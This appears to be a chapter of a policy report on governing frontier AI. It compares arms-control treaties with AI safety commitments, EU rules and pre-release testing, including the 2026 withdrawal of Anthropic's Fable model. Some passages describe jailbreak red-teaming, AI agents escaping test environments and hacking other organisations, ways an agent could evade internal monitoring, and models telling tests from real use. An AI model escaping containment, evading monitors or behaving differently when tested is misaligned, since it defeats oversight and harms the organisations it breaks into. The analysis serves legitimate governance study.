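The evidence fits badly with the explanation that the chemical treaty succeeded because the companies wanted it and the biological protocol failed because they didn't, though that explanation is partly true.

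PhRMA and the biotechnology association had both supported ratification of the chemical treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. That treaty also covers most drug factories, since companies make most medicines by chemical synthesis, so American drug companies were willing to accept international inspectors. In Europe, drug and biotechnology companies, often branches of the same multinationals, worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol, according to Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction*. Rosenberg, who led the Federation's group on the subject and strongly favoured the protocol, thought that US officials had encouraged the industry's complaints and used them to shield their own concerns.

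Mahley denied that drug-industry lobbying had produced the decision (USINFO, 2001). He had an interest in denying it, but his government did have other reasons. It had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country in the talks and did not want foreigners looking at it. American officials had already insisted on exempting many defence facilities from declaration, banning sampling during visits and letting the host country control access. Rosenberg found it disingenuous that they then called the text too weak.

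Biology is also harder to inspect. Mahley somewhat overstated the contrast, because chemical inspectors also faced many sites, including about 20,000 manufacturing plants in the United States alone. The better argument is that a biological attack generally takes far less material than a chemical attack on the same scale. Ward (2004) points out in *The BWC Protocol* that a few kilograms of a biological agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and that equipment in a single room could produce that amount.

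Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until early 2001, thinks the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted definitions that would have protected its own suspected weapons work. Iran, China and others wanted to dismantle Western export controls. In May 2001 a group including China, Iran and Pakistan refused to treat the compromise text as the basis for further negotiation. However, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* quotes an official close to the talks who said that the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol that summer. Both accounts can be true if the other governments were complaining to get a better deal. Ward also had reason to defend his own delegation. But the text needed everyone's consent, and it was clearly not about to be adopted.

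Industry's stance therefore seems to explain part of the protocol's weakness but little of its rejection. The drug companies' demands for limits on access helped make the visits less informative, which gave officials who already disliked the protocol another argument against it. Government commitment differed more between the chemical and biological talks. George H. W. Bush pushed for the chemical treaty as vice-president and completed it as president, while in the 1990s American agencies argued for years over what a biological protocol should be. The chemical companies also joined their talks early enough to change the draft. In the biological talks, Rosenberg noted, the United States submitted no official reports of trial visits. Other countries reported twelve, and all of these found that inspectors could learn something useful without exposing confidential information.

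The chemical manufacturers of 1978 were giving up a product they no longer made, whereas AI developers' future income depends on the models most likely to need restrictions.

### Promises made in Seoul

The first large attempt to write international rules with AI companies was voluntary. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. Under the commitments, set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company would state which levels of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below them. The law firm Freshfields notes that each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those levels.

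Publishing a safety framework was the simplest promise the companies made, and it is easy to check. By late 2025, well after the original deadline, twelve of the twenty had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with nothing published: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The commitments set no penalty for any of the eight.

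The promise not to develop dangerous models is much harder to check, because each company sets its own threshold and largely judges for itself whether its models have reached that threshold. Anthropic's experience shows that this can go wrong even at a company that takes the process seriously.

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of these frameworks. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises it, the company promised to stop developing and deploying if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability and adequate safeguards were not ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise to pause.

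Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also moved more slowly than the company hoped. Finally, one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards for later models alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national-security agencies.

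The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what others do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It includes public, nonbinding safety goals, a risk report every three to six months, and outside review of those reports in some circumstances. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

An executive put the competitive reason more bluntly, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is the careful developer's problem in the two-player table, where taking care alone earns the lowest payoff. The explanation is believable, but a company that had decided its promise was too burdensome would say the same thing. TheZvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes outsiders who think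 that Anthropic broke its word and that no laboratory's safety commitments can now be worth much. They have a point about this kind of commitment at least, because others have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can rewrite as soon as it becomes hard to keep.

Anthropic can fairly reply that the policy had effects before it changed. To meet its own standard, the company built filters that block dangerous biological and chemical requests, and some competitors have adopted similar ones. California, New York and the EU now require leading developers to publish similar policies. Legislators found this easier to require because several companies were already doing it.

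### The EU's code of practice

The European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code of practice. The AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose models but describes them only broadly, and the technical standards that will fill in the details could take up to three years. In the meantime, a company can show that it complies by following the code. Companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act, which the European Commission can now enforce with fines.

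Thirteen independent experts drafted the code between September 2024 and July 2025, taking comments from about a thousand companies, academics, rights-holders and campaign groups. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, compare the four versions:

| Draft | Main changes |
|---|---|
| First | Listed six kinds of systemic risk and set rules on copyright |
| Second | Split the risks into a main group, such as nuclear risks and loss of oversight, and "additional risks for consideration", such as threats to fundamental rights |
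| Third | Made the second group sound more optional still, and made significant concessions to developers on copyright |
| Final | Dropped the two groups, the protection for whistleblowers and the adequacy assessments, but kept outside evaluation of models |

Some of the changes did not favour the companies. Critics had disliked the two-tier list of risks because it made large-scale discrimination look optional, so Torchio and Goodger welcomed its removal. Under the final code, signatories also have to consider whether other dangers, such as harm to users' mental health, have become systemic. Outside evaluators get free access to the most capable versions of new models, although a model "similarly safe" to one that already complies can be exempt.

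Other changes are harder to defend. Dropping whistleblower protection removed one of the few ways regulators could learn about a problem that a company wanted to hide. Developers have to give the regulator their full safety report only when they release a model, which is late if the report describes problems. Torchio and Goodger would like interim reports before release.

Experts in the working groups said that the Commission was transparent about the drafting at the start but much less so from about the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, found that the industry had privileged access to meetings and special workshops. The Trump administration also tried to influence the discussions. Torchio and Goodger still think the Commission managed most of the process skilfully and call the result an acceptable compromise.

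The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. No major Chinese developers are on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI considered the rules on those two subjects harmful.

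Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Some experts outside the company also thought the drafters had read the Act too broadly.

The Commission gave signatories a year's grace for new models and said it would be more lenient with them over fines. They also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. The law behind the code is probably the main reason nearly all the big Western developers signed. A company that refuses must still prove it complies, and will find that harder, whereas in Seoul a company could do nothing and be no worse off.

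IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reported that industry groups found the code too restrictive while civil society found it too deferential to companies. Complaints from both sides are weaker evidence of balance than officials like to think, because both sides would complain about almost any text in the hope of improving the next one.

### What five companies proposed in 2026

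In 2026 the large American developers began to publish plans for how governments should regulate them. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared five plans in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*. For Microsoft they had to rely on a 2023 paper, which the company updated in December with *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026).

| Company | Who tests | Who may block a release | Who bears the cost |
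|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The developer, an independent evaluator and a government agency | The agency | The developer engages the evaluator |
| OpenAI | Independent auditors, with CAISI as the government's central testing body | Not the evaluator; CAISI's power is left open | Public money for CAISI |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to a new industry body; audit firms check each year | Nobody at their own discretion; release depends on certification | The industry funds the body |
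| Microsoft | The developer, independent assessors and, for the most advanced models, the government | The government, under powers set in law beforehand | Governments invest in their own testing capacity |
| Meta | The government, on partly trained models that companies supply | Nobody outside the company | Companies lend models and technical staff |

Google is the most explicit about who would pay. For the other companies, the last column shows who would supply or hire the testers, which only roughly indicates who would ultimately pay.

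Anthropic's plan of June 2026 would give the government the strongest powers over individual models. According to Quartz (2026), it would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's compute threshold, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Developers would test whether their models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, speed up AI development, or lead to a loss of control. A government agency could block or reverse a release. To keep evaluators independent, Anthropic suggests measures such as assigning them to companies at random.

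OpenAI had published its plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the power to block a model's release as the sharpest difference between the two. It also notes that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs in order to work does not exist yet, including definitions of the thresholds and institutions for the assessors. An evaluator without the power to block can still be useful if the public or a court acts on its findings, but a company under commercial pressure could read a worrying report and release the model anyway.

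Google wants a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google's white paper, cites as models bodies such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls the proposed audits "independent, voluntary". At first the auditors would mainly check whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a company could pass by following a poor process.

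Microsoft's December position is much tougher than Google's. Microsoft wants mandatory government testing of the models that define the frontier before they are released. It also wants legislators to create powers in advance that start with demands for information and further tests, and can escalate to limits on a developer's access to computing power. Under its proposal, governments would limit AI that carries out AI research by itself, and tighten those limits as the systems became more autonomous. Microsoft thinks officials should build on what companies already do but make the decisions themselves.

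Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects review before release and says that the United States could lose its lead if releases were delayed by even a month. Meta would instead let the government see models while they are still in training. Officials could learn about dangerous capabilities earlier than under any of the other plans, but they would have no power to act on what they learned.

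Most of these plans concern American law. Microsoft gives the fullest account of the role other countries would play. Under its plan, governments would accept one another's test results where the methods were equivalent, agree on common checks of who is buying large amounts of computing power, and rehearse together for serious incidents. Anthropic thinks a treaty with China on self-improving AI is possible, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to pace itself. Meta asks only for cooperation between American laboratories and their own government.

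### The capture objection

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to favour the companies they are meant to govern. It can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on an industry for information can come to see the problem as the industry does.

Smaller competitors fear rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Pielemeier and colleagues cite Cohere, a Canadian developer, among the companies pushing back against the big laboratories' calls for regulation and asking who gets to define the rules. Civil-society groups worry more about what the rules leave out. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes this argument about Google's proposal, which reserves its special regulator for national-security and public-safety risks and leaves more familiar harms largely to existing law. On this view, Google is helping to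 decide which harms deserve attention before anyone debates specific rules.

Some critics no longer trust the companies. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, many outsiders came to expect it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans, according to TheZvi. This complaint is about broken promises rather than regulatory capture, but it is relevant because Anthropic has more influence on safety rules than most companies, and much of that influence rests on its reputation for caution.

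There are reasonable replies to the concern that companies will write rules to serve themselves. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt nearly every start-up, so at least that plan would not keep small firms out. The five companies also disagree about the most important question, whether a government may stop a release, which is evidence against the view that the industry has agreed on a self-serving set of rules. And a company's interest can coincide with the public's, as it did when the chemical associations asked for wider inspections partly to burden their competitors.

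The strongest argument for including companies is that the rules would be worse without them. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) credits voluntary schemes with moving quickly and getting companies to help write the rules instead of fighting them. But this only justifies listening to the companies. Inspection procedures needed chemical engineers, and tests of frontier models will need people who have built such models. Deciding how much risk the public should bear, however, requires no special knowledge of AI.

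### How to recognise capture

Companies are sometimes right, so whether people with nothing to gain made the same objection is a better test than whether companies got some of what they asked for. Independent security researchers shared the companies' objection in the intrusion-software dispute. But in the talks on biological weapons, trial visits contradicted the companies' claim that inspections would expose their secrets.

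It is also a bad sign when drafters remove a duty late, in private and without a technical explanation. The clearest example is the EU code's whistleblower protection, which would have placed little burden on developers and would not have slowed research. Unequal access to the drafters is a weaker warning sign, since officials writing technical rules will naturally spend more time with engineers than with campaigners.

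If a company can choose its own evaluator, pay it and replace it after a bad report, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. Assigning evaluators at random would help, as would paying them from a common fund to which every developer contributes. Google's proposed body would have both independent and industry representatives on its board, so its independence would depend largely on who held the majority and whether the federal agency could overrule it.

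A heavy burden on small firms doesn't prove that a rule was written to favor large ones. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the chemical treaty's paperwork to weigh proportionately more on small companies, though nobody had designed it to do so. There is more reason to suspect that a large company is seeking an advantage when it asks for an expensive requirement that it already meets and that does little for safety.

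Finally, a temporary arrangement can become permanent. The Federation of American Scientists warns of a decade of voluntary commitments without enforceable accountability. Formal standards are meant to replace the EU's code, which the Commission is due to review by 2027. If the review restores whistleblower protection and requires safety reports before release, the concessions of 2025 will look like they were needed to get the code started. If the grace period and lenient treatment continue instead, critics will have a much stronger case.

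## Testing AI models before they are released

The big developers' plans differ most on whether a government may stop a release. In June 2026, before any of these plans had become law, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released. Until then, pre-release testing of models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour had been voluntary for companies in the US. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do so in May 2026.

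### What a test involves

The kind of access outside testers get limits what they can find. With an ordinary customer's account, they can check a model's safeguards but not its full abilities, since a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to. To measure those abilities, they need a version without the refusals and filters. They learn more if they can also read the model's reasoning and the company's own test results. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give US officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to have its technical staff work alongside the testers.

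The testers then choose which dangers to look for. When the British and American institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. Some tests are sets of questions that a computer can mark. In others, the model works alone on a long task. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox. The model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working one, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. The company concluded that Sol was below its "critical" level of cyber risk, but noted that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model.

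Testers try to get past the safeguards with unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a class of dangerous help. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, using computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip, and also hired human experts.

Testers usually have days or weeks, which is enough to find common weaknesses but not rare ones. Suppose a type of attack succeeds once in 100 tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that 300 of them all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so 300 failures in a row are fairly good evidence that the success rate is below 1%. If the attack succeeds once in 10,000 tries, all 300 will fail 97% of the time. After release, the public could make a million attempts and succeed about 100 times. Real attackers also learn from their failures,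 so they would probably succeed more often than this.

A test of ability shows the least that a model can do, because a model that fails a task may succeed later, when users find better prompts or connect it to better tools. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

In a voluntary test, the company and the testing body see the results, and the public usually gets a summary in a document the company writes. After a bad result, the company can retrain the model, add filters, limit who may use it, or delay the release. It can also release the model anyway, and a government needs some power beyond the testing agreement to prevent this.

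### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which required officials to set up two things within 60 days.

The order provides for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codes, would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory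 licence for developing or releasing a model.

The 30 days end at the planned release to trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave real help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside the order. CAISI could still test such a model under its separate agreements.

### Two models withdrawn

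Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. In the weeks before the release, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams worked for thousands of hours in total to break Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

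At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone, including users in allied countries. The company had ninety minutes to comply, and the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit.

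The government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write code showing the same exploit.

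Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could discover them. If the company's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has published no technical rebuttal. The order looks disproportionate on the public evidence, although officials may have known something they could not publish.

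On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public on 1 July. DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it interrupts customers' harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did.

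### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had spent a month showing GPT-5.6 to the US government. It had planned a general launch, but on 26 June it released the model to only about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices had asked for the limit so that officials could test the model's security before a wider release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI said this arrangement should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from many people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. The general release came on 9 July.

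The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its framework on time but would not publish it. Officials showed it to invited companies the next day. Under the framework, developers can submit closed models, whose parameters the company keeps private, for review under agreed security terms, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework explicitly does not cover open models after their release. Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer their models for review, so the open-weight problem remains unsolved.

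In September, even some people close to the process told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that they still did not know how a company should approach the government, who would review its model, or exactly what made a model covered. Companies that missed the briefing may stay away because they know too little about the review, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

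In August, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release, and it sued on 1 September. The government agreed that month to search for a narrower set of records, but on 30 October it refused to release any of the 30 it had found, which came to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) uses the government's index to describe them: the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that discusses legal authority, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early.

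The government says that disclosing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security", and it is relying partly on an exemption that protects only classified information. In August, however, a White House official defended the secrecy by saying that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. A judge may have to decide whether the exemption applies.

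### Licensing without a licensing law

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that American developers now need government permission to release a model, whatever the order says. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Two weeks after Anthropic lost its models, OpenAI accepted limits that it openly disliked. The Center, which is on the American left, worries that a president could secretly favour one company over another, or give one party's organisation a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other.

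Some people on the free-market right agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the previous administration had done. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blames a lack of preparation. In remarks quoted by PYMNTS, Khan said that officials had dismissed the risks and not hired the experts they needed, so approval now depended on an "almost vibes-based system".

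The administration replies that the framework is voluntary and that the order rules out a mandatory licence. On the June episode, a Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that two weeks of diligent work had protected American leadership in AI and national security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the time was spent making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). The government also argues that it must keep the names of trusted partners secret because they come from the companies' confidential customer lists.

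That last argument is reasonable, but it doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret. A government can publish the rules for getting a licence without naming a company's customers, as it does for other exports.

"Without law" is too strong, though, because Congress has given the Commerce Department wide power over technology exports, including technology shared with foreigners inside the country. But the same statute exempts most decisions under it from public consultation and ordinary review by the courts. The statute is better suited to keeping a machine tool from an enemy than to deciding whether hundreds of millions of people may use a product. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, likewise argues that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

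The Center for American Progress is less convincing when it suggests that the administration was punishing a company for refusing its requests. Anthropic had let the government test Fable for weeks before the launch, and nothing in the public record shows that the company had refused a request about the model. Its cooperation did not protect it. That may be worse for the future of voluntary testing than punishing a refusal, because a company that shares a model early needs to know that a passing result will give it some protection.

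The critics mostly accept that a government may sometimes have to stop a model. The Center concedes that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with disclosure and court review. Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in statute. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who is co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian body to do the work, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A law of this kind could require written reasons, a deadline and an appeal, none of which Anthropic had on 12 June.

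### Britain's institute and the EU's powers

Britain's AISI, which opened in November 2023, has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. Developers give it access voluntarily, partly because its staff are skilled and tell them about weaknesses they can fix. It had about £66 million a year in 2025, whereas the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The British government has since given AISI new funding and offered its testing to other countries. Most countries could not assemble such a team quickly, and one good laboratory serving many governments would save developers from repeating the same tests in each country.

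But the developers of the strongest public models are American, so Britain's offer depends on a decision by the US government. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as uncertain whether the secret framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose the early access that makes its tests useful, and other countries could no longer rely on those tests.

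The European Commission has much more legal power but a shorter record of testing. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the compute threshold for systemic risk. It must then test the model and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers, as The Next Web explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

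These are mostly powers to investigate and correct. The Commission can appoint independent experts to examine a model and demand access to it through an API or, if necessary, to its source code. The Act does not make a developer wait for the Commission's approval before a release, so European users can get a new model as soon as the company is ready to sell it. But the Commission may find a serious problem only after millions of people have started using the model.

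The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

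The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the escapes, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission might argue that an agent inside another company's servers was operating in those conditions. But the Act's drafters were probably thinking of planned trials with real users. If the lawyers are right, Europe's strongest powers apply only after the stage at which these accidents happened.

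American testing has the same gap. A government can examine a model for 30 days before release without learning what the company did with it in the previous three months.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with the ongoing, employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026. They can examine training, how staff use unreleased models, and the systems that monitor those models, as well as the finished product.

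Short visits suggest that researchers testing inside an AI company can find problems that a test of the released product would probably miss. One researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways an agent could have escaped the monitoring. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. It now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

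METR then used Anthropic's internal data to examine how fast the company was progressing. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after the assessment appeared, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy, though it said it based this on expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones.

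Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This reason is plausible and makes sense for safety, because AI companies are already racing each other and the evidence could help them speed up their research. But a company hiding embarrassing evidence could give the same reason. Readers know that METR saw the evidence and thought it important, but they can't check its judgement. It would be useful for a government agency to have the right to read the full version as well.

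Bank supervision is the closest comparison. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently at the largest banks. The examiners can see almost any record and keep what they learn confidential, and the agency can order a bank to change its practices. The banks pay for this through compulsory fees, but they can't choose their examiners or send them away.

An AI evaluator has a much weaker position. It needs the company's agreement to work, cannot order the company to do anything, and may find the arrangement ended or narrowed next time. METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one reason for leniency. However, it has accepted free access to models, and it still needs the companies' goodwill to do its next study.

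Legal powers have not always made bank examiners effective either. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision at its request and found that examiners deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs. Segarra said she was dismissed for refusing to soften a critical finding, while the New York Fed said it was for her performance. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

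A dispute at OpenAI shows that an evaluator also depends on the company's own staff. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with the evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

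Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI is entitled to protect its secrets, and even a well-meaning researcher can disclose confidential information. OpenAI also did not prevent METR from publishing its critical report on the monitoring system two weeks later. But other employees will have noticed that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that, by one account, involved talking to an evaluator. Whatever OpenAI intended, they may now answer evaluators' questions more cautiously. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, and protection for those who follow them, would help both sides.

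### What a 30-day hold costs

One way to measure the cost of waiting is the length of task that a model can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every *d* days, a hold of *h* days leaves users with a fraction 2^(−*h*/*d*) of what they would otherwise have had. With a doubling time of four months, or about 122 days, a 30-day hold gives

2^(−30/122) ≈ 0.84,

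so users are about 16% behind. Where they could have given the model a ten-hour task, they can give it one of about eight hours and 25 minutes.

METR's early measurements gave a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about four months towards the end of that period. If Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast as they were then, their doubling time is closer to two months. The table shows how far behind users fall at each rate when a model's release is held.

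| Doubling time | 14-day hold | 30-day hold | 90-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4% | 9% | 25% |
| 4 months | 8% | 16% | 40% |
| 2 months | 15% | 29% | 64% |

If every model waits 30 days, the loss does not build up. Users in 2030 will still be 30 days behind, and the models available to them will have improved just as fast. The hold adds less than 30 days if officials test while the company finishes its own checks. If the company would have needed 20 of those days anyway, the hold adds ten, and users are only about 6% behind.

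Most people would hardly notice if testing delayed a new model's release, because the old model can already handle tasks like drafting letters or fixing short programs. The delay would affect people working at the limit of what models can do, such as researchers on long problems and security teams looking for flaws before attackers find them. The June order partly allows for the security teams by giving trusted partners early access, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software is unlikely to be on a secret list of partners.

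A hold also puts a company at a disadvantage when it applies to that company alone. If two developers finish similar models in the same week and the government holds back one for a month, customers will go to the other, and some will stay there. A rule that sets the same review period for everyone avoids this problem, unlike case-by-case decisions such as those of June and July.

An unplanned withdrawal does more damage than the formula implies. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, which at a four-month doubling time would put users about 10% behind. But Anthropic's customers had already started building products on it and had to switch models the evening it was withdrawn.

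Mark Zuckerberg's warning that the United States could lose its lead through a delay of even a month applies only partly to this kind of hold. A company waiting to release one model can go on training the next and can use the finished one in its own research. It does lose a month of sales and of learning from customers, which could matter to a firm that needs money for chips. Because the hold does not restrict work inside the company, it also does not stop an agent from escaping during development or a model from speeding up the building of its successor.

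Faster progress makes each day of testing more expensive, as the bottom row of the table shows. It also makes each new model less like the last one tested, so testers have more to check in the same time. Starting tests during training, as Meta has proposed, would ease both problems, provided officials could also act on what they found.

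## Checking compliance without exposing trade secrets

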